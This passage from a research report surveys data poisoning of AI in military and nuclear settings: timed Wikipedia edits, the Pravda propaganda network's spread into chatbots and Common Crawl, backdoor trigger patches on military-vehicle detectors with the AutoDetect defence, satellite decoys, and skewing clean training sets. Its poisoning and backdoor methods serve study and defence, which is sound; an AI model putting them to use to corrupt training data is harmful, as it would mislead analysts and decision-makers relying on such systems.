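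The copying of Wikipedia followed a public schedule and took articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could estimate when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. About a third of reverted edits stayed up for more than an hour. From these two facts, they estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would have survived into the English copy. For ethical reasons, they did not test this with real edits. They considered the estimate conservative, but expected Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive accounts to stop anyone from poisoning 6.5% of the encyclopedia.

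The estimate gives a value of 6.5% for s, the fraction of planted documents that survives collection, in the earlier formula 250/s. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles in the copy would therefore have to make about 3,800 timed edits within the day or so that the copying takes, and volunteers would probably notice. An attacker who picked neglected articles might need fewer edits. Some smaller editions are also easier to poison than the English one. Across the 35 other languages the team studied, estimates ranged from under 1% to about 25%, and 22 were higher than the English figure. Models that process foreign-language material, as intelligence tools must, tend to rely more heavily on those editions.

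Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day so that trusted editors' corrections could be added. On English Wikipedia, a one-day wait would catch about 90% of the edits that volunteers eventually reverse, while a five-minute wait would catch 50%. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues reported no change to the copying procedure.

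The team also looked for signs that somebody had already used lapsed domains to poison two of the image collections. They found one suspicious domain, whose new owner was serving advertisements. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists the Wikipedia and LAION work among real-world cases of poisoning. That work belongs with the laboratory evidence, because the researchers showed that the attacks were feasible but did not poison any public dataset.

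### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is an observed case, though cruder than either of those attacks. It is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat and counted more than 190 sites, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model. A year later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted about 150. Axios reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) that about 40 of those were Russian-language sites with domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine.

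The sites do no original reporting and instead copy from Russian state media, officials and friendly influencers. NewsGuard put their output at 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 10,000 a day. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a Washington group that studies disinformation, warned that the network's content was probably flooding the training data of language models. It called the tactic "LLM grooming" because it inferred, as many others have, that the content is meant mainly for software rather than human readers.

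NewsGuard then tested ten leading chatbots and reported in March 2025 that they repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. The figure was widely cited. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* presents it alongside the statement that the articles enter the training data of major chatbots. NewsGuard's test could not establish this, because a chatbot connected to a search engine may repeat a claim it learned in training or one it has just found on a web page, and the two answers can look identical.

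### Grooming or gaps

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. On one day in April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 questions, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, and nearly all of those came from Copilot. Only four of the 34 used the citation to support the false claim.

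Part of the gap between 33% and 5% comes from differences in method. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard published neither its full set of questions nor its scoring rules, used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and counted answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation. Their own audit is open and careful, but its 416 answers come from only 13 questions, so a few different questions could have changed the result considerably. Developers have since replaced the models that both teams tested.

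The cause is also disputed. Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for such a subject finds the Pravda article because there is hardly anything else. All 34 citations came in answers to narrow questions, such as ones about particular laboratories in Ukraine or Armenia, and none in answers to the three questions about well-known claims that reputable media had already debunked. The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

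That last step is doubtful. A flood of articles should have the most effect where no other coverage competes with it, so a successful campaign would also show up mainly on narrow questions. Alyukov and colleagues allow that someone may create a void artificially. A gap in coverage and an effort to fill it with propaganda can both be part of the explanation, and the network may well benefit from voids it did not create. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that ordinary users often encounter this material.

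Military users differ from ordinary users because they ask about subjects that few independent sources cover, such as activity at one air base or the equipment of one missile brigade. An answer about who started the war in Ukraine, by contrast, will draw on thousands of sources. About a third of the answers that cited a Pravda site without endorsing its claim presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports". For an analyst, an invented dispute about whether a unit has moved could be nearly as harmful as a false statement that it has.

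### What is known about training

Citations are evidence of retrieval. Evidence about training has to come from examining the data or the model's parameters, and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) tried both. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) audits Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as raw material for training. Each monthly release holds roughly 2 billion items. The archive contained 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a machine-readable directory of its pages, which makes them easy for a crawler to collect.

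Archived pages are available for training, but a developer may filter them out. DFRLab therefore tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, by giving it the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it could continue the text word for word. The test could only show what had happened to older propaganda, not whether any model had learned from Pravda, because Meta's data for the model ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

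The model reproduced almost verbatim a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Common Crawl saved empty copies of most pages from Glassbridge, a group of pro-Chinese sites, because its software does not run the script that loads their text.

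The evidence supports two findings: at least one model learned a piece of Russian state propaganda closely enough to recite it, and a large amount of Pravda text is now where developers will find it. These findings are narrower than DFRLab's conclusion that someone has already compromised the training data of language models. A model that can recite an article when given its first line may still answer a direct question correctly. Models also memorise only a small part of their training text, so a model may have absorbed some of Doppelgänger's claims even if it cannot recite the articles.

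DFRLab also cites the finding that 250 documents can compromise a model. It is misleading to compare that number with the 40,000 Pravda articles, which are 160 times as many, because the 250 documents all trained the model to give one response to one rare phrase, while the Pravda articles make many different claims in ordinary language. The company-preference experiment by Graf and colleagues, with a poisoning rate of 0.1%, and the medical experiment by Alber and colleagues, with a rate of 0.001%, are better comparisons. The Pravda pages make up about 0.002% of a single Common Crawl release, which is a fiftieth of the rate in the Graf experiment and twice the rate in the Alber experiment.

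The right comparison probably depends on the subject. If thousands of other pages discuss the same thing, a 0.002% share is likely to have little influence. But if only the network has published a claim, nearly all the training text about it will come from the network, however large the archive is. The data voids that Alyukov and colleagues found in search results should exist in training data too, although nobody has yet measured their effect there.

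Developers can filter out this propaganda before training. The team behind the TildeOpen model removed the Pravda sites and other blacklisted domains from its data. *TildeOpen LLM* describes this kind of filtering as, to the team's knowledge, new in language-model training, which suggests that other developers either don't do it or don't publish that they do. Hershkovitz writes that the Pravda network has also placed material in several language editions of Wikipedia. A filter that blocks only the network's own sites would miss that material.

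### GenAI.mil

On 9 December 2025 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial AI models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said at the launch that 3 million employees, service members and contractors would have AI on their desktops by the end of the week (DefenseScoop, 2025). Google's Gemini was the first model on the site, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

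People took up the platform quickly. Michael counted 80,000 AI users in the department in December and 1.5 million by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). By late September, the platform had drawn more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). It handles sensitive but unclassified information. In *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, Lopez lists planning, policy, logistics and administration among the uses of the ChatGPT version.

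The platform is open to both kinds of contamination. In its launch announcement, the War Department (2025) advertised Gemini as "web-grounded against Google Search", which means it looks up web pages while answering. The department presented this as a way to make answers more reliable, and it probably does reduce outright fabrication. But a propaganda page could also reach a military user soon after publication, without the model having been trained on it. An administrator can block such a site once someone identifies it, but that would not remove a claim the model had learned in training.

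It is hard to judge how much the Common Crawl findings apply to these models. DFRLab thinks the archive matters most to developers outside the leading laboratories and expects smaller developers to filter less rigorously. Google, OpenAI and xAI have more resources for cleaning data, but they do not publish a full account of their current models' training data. No public evidence shows that Pravda text, or any other deliberately poisoned data, has changed how a model on GenAI.mil behaves.

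### One source, many systems

A poisoned page can spread because developers reuse each other's work. An archive copies the page, a dataset maintainer takes it from the archive, and several companies train models on the dataset. Each company then sells versions of its model to many customers. Carlini and colleagues saw the early part of this chain in their logs. Developers seldom downloaded the largest image collections whole, since those collections mostly served as sources for other people's smaller datasets.

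War Department staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents on GenAI.mil within six months, and in June 2026 the department moved GAMECHANGER, its tool for searching policy documents, onto the platform. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that staff must run a piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Under a rule like that, a model's error can get into papers whose readers never used the model. Hershkovitz adds that human analysts also consult Wikipedia and other open sources, so the person checking the model's answer may be relying on the same corrupted page.

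Having several models helps less than it might seem. Lopez writes that users can now get "a first, second and third opinion". Suppose each of three models has a 5% chance of repeating a certain false claim. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three repeat it is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or about 1 in 8,000. If the errors all come from one web source that the three companies either caught or missed together, the chance is 5%, which is 400 times higher. The truth for real models presumably lies in between, since the companies filter their data differently. A user who sees three matching answers has no way of telling which case applies.

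Using models from several companies protects against a fault in one company's model, such as sabotage by an employee. Limits on Chinese models with downloadable weights guard against a different supplier problem, but they do little about poisoned data on the web, because American models learn from the web too.

### Why a classified network does not clean a model

The department also uses commercial models for classified work. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a May 2026 announcement, lists eight companies that will put their technology on classified networks. They include all three suppliers of GenAI.mil's models, one of which, xAI, is now part of SpaceX. The stated purposes include combining data and supporting decisions in complex operations. The Maven Smart System, the military's main tool for analysing battlefield data, already used commercial models.

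A classified network protects secrets and keeps out most intruders by controlling who can reach a system and where its data can go. But a company trains its model before the model reaches that network, largely on public data, and technicians then install a file of finished parameters. Copying the file to a secure building doesn't change the parameters, so any backdoor or falsehood the model learned in training remains in the secure copy.

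Isolating a system from the internet gives some protection against poisoning. The system cannot retrieve a propaganda page directly, although its users may still load open-source reports into it. Isolation also makes a backdoor harder for an attacker to test and, unless analysts type the trigger themselves, harder to set off. But if the supplier later found the poison and corrected its public model, the isolated copy would stay corrupted until somebody replaced it.

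A contract dispute has given a rough idea of how long it takes to replace a military language model. Anthropic wanted terms that barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon refused, labelled the company a supply-chain risk in early 2026 and ordered staff to remove its products. A federal judge ruled against the Pentagon's actions that August, while a second case continued. The removal order had the same practical effect as the discovery of a poisoned model, although the dispute had nothing to do with poisoned data. In September, some six months after the order, Michael told Vincent that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. He also said it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model".

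The department might move faster if it learned that a model was dangerous, but outsiders know little about how it checks. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the department had given Congress and the public no meaningful details of its testing and safeguards. She asked how it validates AI-generated targeting information and how it compares the accuracy of different suppliers' models. She did not ask what data the companies had trained the models on.

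### The gap in what is public about nuclear work

It is not publicly known whether any of these models is used in nuclear work. The department's announcements about GenAI.mil and the classified networks do not mention nuclear forces, but this is weak evidence either way because a press release would be unlikely to list such a use. The department offers GenAI.mil to its whole workforce, so people in the nuclear commands can presumably use it for unclassified tasks such as drafting and logistics, which are very different from helping to assess a missile warning.

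The classified agreements are harder to interpret. Their wording is broad enough to cover intelligence on foreign nuclear forces, and an analyst working on that subject may have access to the same commercial models as everyone else on the network. No public source shows which of the eight companies' models, if any, a nuclear command uses, what documents those models can retrieve, or whether anyone has tested them for backdoors. The open web could in principle influence a nuclear assessment this way, but what happens after a model reaches the classified network is conjecture.

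## Image recognition trained on military vehicles and missile sites

Pictures of tanks and missile launchers are much scarcer than the billions of web pages used to train language models, and armed forces rarely publish their own. Most research on poisoned image recognition therefore uses everyday photographs. An exception is *AutoDetect*, by Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch applied-research organisation. They poisoned object detectors trained on military vehicles and then looked for a way to detect the poisoning.

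An image classifier gives one label to a whole picture. An object detector draws a labeled box around each object it finds, so an attacker can try to remove a box, add one or change a label.

### Poisoned pictures of tanks and trucks

The team could not find a large public collection of military pictures, so they built a small one, MilCivVeh, from images already online. It has 1,456 pictures with 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. Most of the pictures were taken from the ground and show vehicles filling much of the frame, whereas drone or satellite images would show them small and from above.

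The attack came from *BadDet* (2022), an early paper on backdoors in object detectors. It describes four aims: making a non-existent object appear, making a real one disappear, changing the label of one object, and changing the labels of all the objects in a picture. Liezenga and colleagues chose the last. The attacker adds a small coloured square patch to some of the training pictures and labels every object in them "military truck". If the attack works, the trained detector labels a tank as a military truck whenever the patch is in view. The team thought the invisible image changes used in many laboratory attacks were unrealistic here, because an opponent would struggle to edit images inside a secured military system but could fix a printed panel to a tank.

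They made the patch slightly see-through, to imitate changes in light and to make it less conspicuous. Each pixel under it took the value

0.2 × original picture + 0.8 × patch

The researchers fine-tuned two widely used detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, with nine patch sizes from 10 to 50 pixels wide. The table shows the lowest and highest results across those sizes. The F1 score measures performance on clean pictures by combining the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects the detector finds.

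| Detector | Poisoning rate | F1 score on clean pictures | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | 94.2% | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77.4 to 86.0% | 17.3 to 28.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62.0 to 75.1% | 35.0 to 52.2% |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | 94.9% | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 87.9 to 92.2% | 5.2 to 10.0% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 79.9 to 86.1% | 17.3 to 39.4% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 64.6 to 76.7% | 37.1 to 49.5% |

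This attack is weak. To fool the detector about half the time, the attacker had to corrupt 40% of the dataset, which lowered the detector's score on clean images by roughly 20 to 30 points, a drop any developer would notice. When the attacker corrupted only 20%, the drop was easier to miss, but the attack worked at most 10% of the time.

Even these success rates probably overstate the patch's effect. Liezenga and colleagues found that, in many cases, the poisoned detectors mistook objects for trucks about as frequently in clean pictures as in patched ones. A model that ignored the patch and repeated the wrong labels in the proportion it had seen in training would score 30% at a poisoning rate of 30%, and 40% at 40%. The measured rates are not far from that. The attack seems to have degraded the detectors in general more than it gave them a backdoor.

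The percentages are hard to interpret because the dataset is small. An attacker would need to plant fewer than 440 pictures to poison 30% of MilCivVeh, but the detector would then have few clean pictures from which to learn that only the patch matters. The original *BadDet* attack did better at the same poisoning rate on larger civilian collections, with success rates of 48.5% and 75.7% against YOLOv3. The TNO team did not test a large military collection, so their results do not show whether a few hundred poisoned pictures would be enough to compromise a detector trained on one.

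Newer attacks on detectors are much stronger. In *BadDet+* (2026), the trigger made everyday objects disappear or change class in 97 to 99% of cases. Accuracy on images without the trigger fell by about one point on two of the three detectors tested and by about six on the third. Making an object disappear is also closer to what someone hiding a launcher would want.

Liezenga and colleagues were most worried about clean-label attacks, which they expected to need less poison and to pass a manual inspection. *Attacking by Aligning* (2023) had already described one for object detectors, which leaves the labels unchanged and teaches the detector to associate the trigger with empty background. In *BadDet+*'s comparison, the clean-label attack made objects disappear only 32 to 38% of the time, or 55 to 80% in a variant. For now, hiding the poison from inspectors seems to make the attack somewhat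 less reliable.

### Finding the patch with an autoencoder

The TNO team wanted a quick check that a developer could run on a dataset before training a model. Many existing defences were unsuitable because they require access to the detector or changes to its design, and an armed force may use many different detectors. Others locate the patch and erase it, which takes more computing than just warning that it is there. The team also preferred to keep the poisoned pictures, since they could reveal what an opponent was attempting.

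Researchers tried four methods that factories use to spot defective products. On everyday photographs, three did no better than chance and the fourth did only slightly better. These methods rely on all normal pictures looking nearly alike, as photographs of one type of screw do, but street scenes and battlefields vary too much. One method also needed more than 100 gigabytes of memory.

The team's own method, AutoDetect, uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture into a shorter code and then rebuilds it. The code can't hold every detail, so the network fills in the rest from what it has learned about how pictures usually look. It rebuilds grass, sky and metal fairly well, but a strange coloured square badly. The difference between the original and the rebuilt picture is called the reconstruction error.

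AutoDetect averages this error over every 25-by-25-pixel slice of the picture. It first does so for a small set of pictures known to be clean and records the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the slice errors. For each new picture, it takes the worst slice, with error e, and flags the picture if

Φ((e − μ) / σ) > t

Here Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value, and t is a threshold the user sets, with 0.95 or higher recommended. The autoencoder was trained on everyday photographs. The method needed only 99 clean military pictures, all from MilCivVeh, which is few enough for someone to check by hand.

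The researchers measured each method's performance by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen poisoned picture a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AutoDetect scored 0.941 on the military pictures and 0.965 and 0.970 on two civilian collections. The best competing method on the military pictures, a patch-removal method called PAD, scored 0.902 there but only 0.633 on the largest civilian collection.

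Half the pictures in these tests contained a patch, but the share in a real dataset would probably be far smaller. On one civilian collection, AutoDetect classified 95% of pictures correctly. If it made errors at the same rate on clean and poisoned pictures, then in a dataset of 100,000 pictures with 250 poisoned ones, it would flag about 238 of the poisoned pictures and nearly 5,000 clean ones. Reviewing the roughly 5,200 flagged pictures would still take far less work than reviewing all 100,000. But a developer who deleted every flagged picture would lose 5% of the clean data, and the unusual pictures in that 5% might be the most useful for training.

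AutoDetect has more trouble with small patches. With the standard 25-pixel slice, it did barely better than chance on patches 10 or 15 pixels wide. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches can poison a model well enough to matter, but their own attack results give some reason to disagree. At a poisoning rate of 30%, the most successful patch was 10 pixels wide against YOLOv10 and 15 pixels wide against YOLOv3. Those results varied erratically with patch size, though, so the small patches' success may be due to chance.

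Liezenga and colleagues inserted every patch digitally, and a painted panel on a muddy vehicle may behave differently. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, caution that attacks developed in the laboratory often have different effects outside it. They found the AI of an experimental Royal Navy uncrewed boat vulnerable to both poisoning and patches. Liezenga and colleagues also did not test whether removing the flagged pictures and retraining would produce a reliable detector, and they expect AutoDetect to do poorly against poison that uses no patch.

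### Satellite pictures and their suppliers

Image recognition for nuclear purposes relies mostly on satellite images, which analysts use to count missile silos, look for mobile launchers and check whether states are keeping arms-control commitments. Much of this work happens outside government. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* describes how researchers at the Federation of American Scientists used commercial imagery to find more than 100 suspected silos under construction in western China.

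Jingjie He's *The emerging AI battlespace* (2026), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, explains why such analysts want help from AI. There are too few trained people to look at all the imagery, and they overlook faint patterns and often search without knowing quite what they are looking for. In one of her examples, machine learning helped to identify a possible centrifuge assembly plant under construction in Iran. SCSP, an American think tank, wants governments to adopt computer vision faster. Its *Sensing the Threat* (2026) calls the technology mature for detecting changes over wide areas and tracking objects such as launchers, and attributes its limited use to slow adoption.

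Jingjie He, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, lists data poisoning among four threats to this kind of image recognition. The other three are fooling a finished model, extracting its training data and copying the model. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*, a 2022 survey of the field, describes experiments that support the concern about poisoning, although they used civilian scenes. Researchers planted backdoors in models that classify land use in overhead images, and one team hid the trigger so well that the poisoned images looked normal. It is still unclear whether the same methods would work on a model that detects missile launchers.

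An attacker could poison a model that recognizes military vehicles or missile sites through public image collections. Liezenga and colleagues write that military developers increasingly use open datasets and pretrained models because working without them is very slow and sometimes impossible. In *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a thesis at the US Marine Corps staff college, Strom (2021) imagines an attacker who posts subtly altered but correctly labelled pictures of military vehicles across the web for an enemy to collect.

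Strom then compared poisoning with disguising the vehicle, using a simple classifier that separates two clusters of simulated points. To make it misclassify a chosen point, he could either move that point or plant one false training example. The false example had to be about 165 times larger than the direct change, and it cut the classifier's accuracy by more than a fifth. Real vehicle detectors are far more complicated, and an attacker could plant more than one example, but the result suggests that a state wanting to hide a launcher may find camouflage easier than poisoning.

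Attackers can also corrupt the data through labelling, because it takes expertise that few organisations have enough of. Jingjie He notes that Amnesty International and its partners drew on 28,600 volunteers for a project on satellite images of Darfur. If several people label each picture, they can outvote one dishonest volunteer, but there is no such check on a contractor who labels all the pictures alone. Spotting a wrong label may also require specialist knowledge. According to Scale AI, an American company that labels data and sells AI to the military, analysts recognise some Soviet-designed air-defence sites by a hexagonal pattern in the ground with launchers around it and a radar near the centre. A reviewer who did not know this could approve a picture of such a site labelled as farmland.

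Commercial imagery can come already labelled. NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell* describes how, in early 2026, the Shanghai company MizarVision published satellite pictures of American forces in the Middle East on which AI tools had marked aircraft and missile defences. UNITED24 Media's *China's AI Satellites Are Helping Iran Hunt US Bases, Intelligence Warns*, citing ABC News, reports that American defence intelligence officials believe Iran's Revolutionary Guards used the company's datasets to plan strikes. No public evidence suggests that anyone corrupted the labels. But if a military trained its own detector on a dataset like this, the detector would learn the supplier's labelling errors, whether accidental or deliberate.

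### The adversary as a source of training data

Unlike the attackers in these cases, a state with nuclear missiles may not need to tamper with a picture, a label or a model. It decides where its launchers park, when they leave their garages and which weapons it shows at parades, and foreign cameras record what it has chosen. Outside analysts often depend on such pictures. Carnegie Corporation of New York describes how Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists counts nuclear weapons partly from satellite images because official disclosures are scarce. The federation's *Tracking the DF Express* is a guide to judging Chinese media and public data as evidence about nuclear forces.

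Suppose a state parks dummy launchers in a field, and a foreign analyst mistakes them for real ones and labels the satellite image "launcher". The image is authentic, its provenance is fully documented, and its cryptographic hash would match because nobody has altered the file. If the state did this to mislead a model, it has poisoned the training data without breaking into any system. The effect on the model is the same, though accidental, if the state meant only to fool the analyst.

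Decoys have led military forces to misidentify targets. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers. According to Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle*, aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers and special forces claimed around 20 more. The official American survey of the air war could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. It concluded that most and perhaps all of the targets had been decoys, tanker trucks and other objects that looked like launchers to the sensors. If someone had trained a model on those strike reports, most of the roughly 100 examples labelled "launcher" could have shown something else. Sensors have improved greatly since then, and Loss cites two scholars who consider 1991 a poor guide to a modern missile hunt.

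A state could use staged exercises to distort what a model treats as normal. Change detection compares new images with a baseline, which depends partly on the observed state's own behavior. Suppose a model raises an alert for events that happen on fewer than one day in 100. If a missile brigade drives out of its base once a month for no military reason, its departures will be too frequent to trigger an alert, even when it leaves for war. Similarly, a state that tested a new missile only on unusual trajectories would give the developers of the Space Force's missile-warning filter few examples of the path it planned to use in war. No public source shows that a state has staged an exercise or chosen a test path to shape a rival's model.

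*A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) describes a flaw called a latent class, which deception of this kind could produce. The researchers relabelled all the training pictures of one category as another, then trained a model that had no label for the first category. The attack needs no trigger, because every later example of the hidden category should get the wrong label. Ordinary tests would miss the problem, since the developer's clean pictures contain no examples of the hidden category. The paper suggests that an attacker could use this to make a model classify a "foe" as a "friend", but its experiments used small collections of everyday pictures. A new launcher disguised as a civilian lorry might have a similar effect if honest analysts labelled every picture of it "lorry".

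Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation is the best-known theorist of such deception. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) rejected the promise that AI would let commanders see everything on the battlefield and wrote that "technologies of misdirection are winning". Geist developed this argument in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. Karadeniz (2025), in a review of the same title, describes the book's idea of "fog-of-war machines", systems that combine false signals, radar deception and AI-generated fakes to confuse an enemy.

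Two of Geist's arguments bear on training data, though he makes them about finding an enemy's forces in wartime. Lin (2025) explains in another review, *More Data Is Not the Answer*, that sensor data may be faulty or planted, and that whoever uses it needs a theory of which data to distrust. That theory cannot come from the same data. A developer with 1,000 pictures of supposed launchers has the same problem, because the pictures may not show which launchers are real, and more pictures of the same decoys would only make the model more confident.

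The other argument is that the side that is hiding knows its own equipment and can test its countermeasures in simulations, while the side that is searching has to guess. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) makes a similar assumption about radar recognition. It considers an attacker who uses detailed knowledge of its own vehicles to generate artificial radar images, then trains a substitute for the enemy's model on them. This attacker wants to fool a model that has already been trained, but the same knowledge would help in designing a decoy that foreign analysts would label as real.

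Other specialists expect the searching side to gain. Lin cites Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms-control negotiator, who fears that widespread sensors and large-scale data analysis will make even mobile missiles and submarines easy to find. A good decoy must look right to cameras, radar and heat sensors for as long as anyone watches, and its owner cannot tell which pictures end up in a foreign training set. Analysts may also identify a decoy through agents or intercepted messages. They can then use their pictures of it to teach a model to tell decoys from launchers.

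Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that Chinese troops are learning to change how their vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that AI misidentifies them, and to feed poisoned data to an opponent's systems. This is evidence that China's military intends to use these methods and is teaching them, but not that the methods have worked.

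### Scarce examples and synthetic replacements

Deceptive pictures do more harm when there are few genuine ones. In SPIE's *Satellite warriors*, the non-proliferation analyst Jeffrey Lewis says that analysts never see a nuclear weapon or missile and are "lucky if we see a vehicle carrying one". Instead, they draw inferences from bases and factories. Scale AI lists mobile missile launchers among the rare objects that are hard for AI because there are few real observations of them.

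The public radar data used for research are also limited. MSTAR is a standard collection of pictures of military vehicles made with synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) reports that MSTAR's main subset has 2,747 training pictures of ten vehicle types, with only one vehicle (one serial number) for each type. The test pictures show the same ten vehicles from an angle that differs by only two degrees, so a model could score very well without having learned to recognise a second tank of the same type.

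Researchers were still testing on MSTAR in 2026, when *SRAW-Attack* repeated an earlier warning that models trained on such pictures learn too much from the background. If all the available pictures of a new launcher came from one exercise area, chosen by the launcher's owner, a model might learn to recognise the area instead of the launcher.

Scarcity also creates an imbalance. Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures of launchers and 9,900 of other vehicles. A model that never reports a launcher is right 99% of the time, and Loss warns that training can push a model towards this useless answer. A common remedy is to give the rare class more weight in the training loss. With N pictures in total, two classes and n pictures in a given class, each picture in that class gets the weight

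N / (2 × n)

Each launcher picture then has a weight of 50 and each of the others about 0.5, so one launcher picture counts as much as 99 pictures of other vehicles. If ten of the launcher pictures show decoys, they make up only 0.1% of the dataset but 5% of the weighted loss. They are also a tenth of the examples from which the model learns what a launcher looks like.

Developers also fill the gap with synthetic pictures, made by varying real ones or generating new ones from a 3D computer model. Loss expected training on synthetic launchers to cause false alarms because some ordinary vehicles would resemble them. Some of his broader doubts about image recognition, from 2019, are now dated, but this one concerns the data and still applies when the synthetic pictures don't closely resemble real launchers.

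Synthetic data can also multiply a deception. Suppose a developer has 40 real pictures, 10 of which show decoys, and makes 100 variants of each. The new dataset has 4,000 pictures, 1,000 of them based on decoys. The poisoned share is still 25%, but the model now trains on the decoys' false features in many kinds of weather, light and terrain. Generating pictures from a 3D model of the launcher is riskier, because if the designers took its shape from a parade mock-up, every synthetic picture would contain the same error.

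A developer who knows a launcher's true dimensions from another source can counteract decoys in the training data by generating enough accurate synthetic images to outnumber them. How far biased training data could distort assessments of an adversary's strategic forces is still a research question. *Sara Al-Sayed*, the Union of Concerned Scientists' profile of one of its fellows, lists it among her current subjects.

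One advantage of a small dataset is that experts can look at every picture in it. They would probably notice a coloured patch or a tank labelled as a truck, but they would be much less likely to recognise a well-made dummy launcher as fake, since it was built to deceive people like them.

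## Machine learning in nuclear plants and facility security

A nuclear plant's instruments record its pumps, valves and temperatures around the clock, so operators have plenty of data for training models, although little of it shows anything going wrong. In December 2020, two researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government centre for nuclear energy research, wrote two reports on how AI could help nuclear security and how attackers could corrupt it. *Artificial Intelligence for Digital Security and Protections* (Sample and Eggers, 2020) concentrates on types of attack and recovery from them. *Vulnerabilities in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications and Data* (Eggers and Sample, 2020) covers the uses of AI and what might happen if someone poisoned the data for each.

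| Use | Typical training data | Possible effect of poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting materials | Pictures of sound and damaged concrete | The model misses cracks |
| Setting maintenance priorities | Equipment readings and repair records | Urgent work drops down the list and equipment fails unexpectedly |
| Spotting insider threats | Staff logins, downloads, and entries and exits | Suspicious behaviour passes as normal |
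| Recognising faces at the gate | Photographs of staff | The system admits an intruder or stops an employee |
| Tracing stolen material | Simulated searches for a radioactive source | A drone loses the trail or sends responders the wrong way |
| Accounting for nuclear material | Scales, flowmeters and radiation monitors | Nobody notices that material is missing |

These effects are the researchers' untested judgements. Eggers and Sample wrote that nuclear security made only limited use of AI in 2020, and that some of these uses might take another three to ten years to arrive. They thought attackers were much more likely to choose simpler cyber or physical methods. In their example of a backdoor, a face-recognition system works well except that it identifies a person with a small sticker on their face as an employee.

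### Skewing a model with genuine records

One of Sample and Eggers's main findings is that an attacker can corrupt a model by changing the quantities and groupings of clean data. They offer no experiment to support this, but simple arithmetic shows how it could happen.

Suppose a plant has 10,000 photographs of concrete walls, and a faint dark line appears in 500 of them. In 300 photographs the line is a hairline crack, and in the other 200 it is a harmless mark left by the mould. If the model cannot tell the two kinds of line apart, the best it can do is learn how often a faint line is a crack:

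300 / (300 + 200) = 60%

A model that picks the likelier answer will report every faint line as a crack. Now suppose someone deletes 200 of the 300 crack photographs before training:

100 / (100 + 200) = 33%

The model now treats every faint line as harmless, so it misses all the hairline cracks. The attacker added no false records, and every remaining photograph is genuine and correctly labelled.

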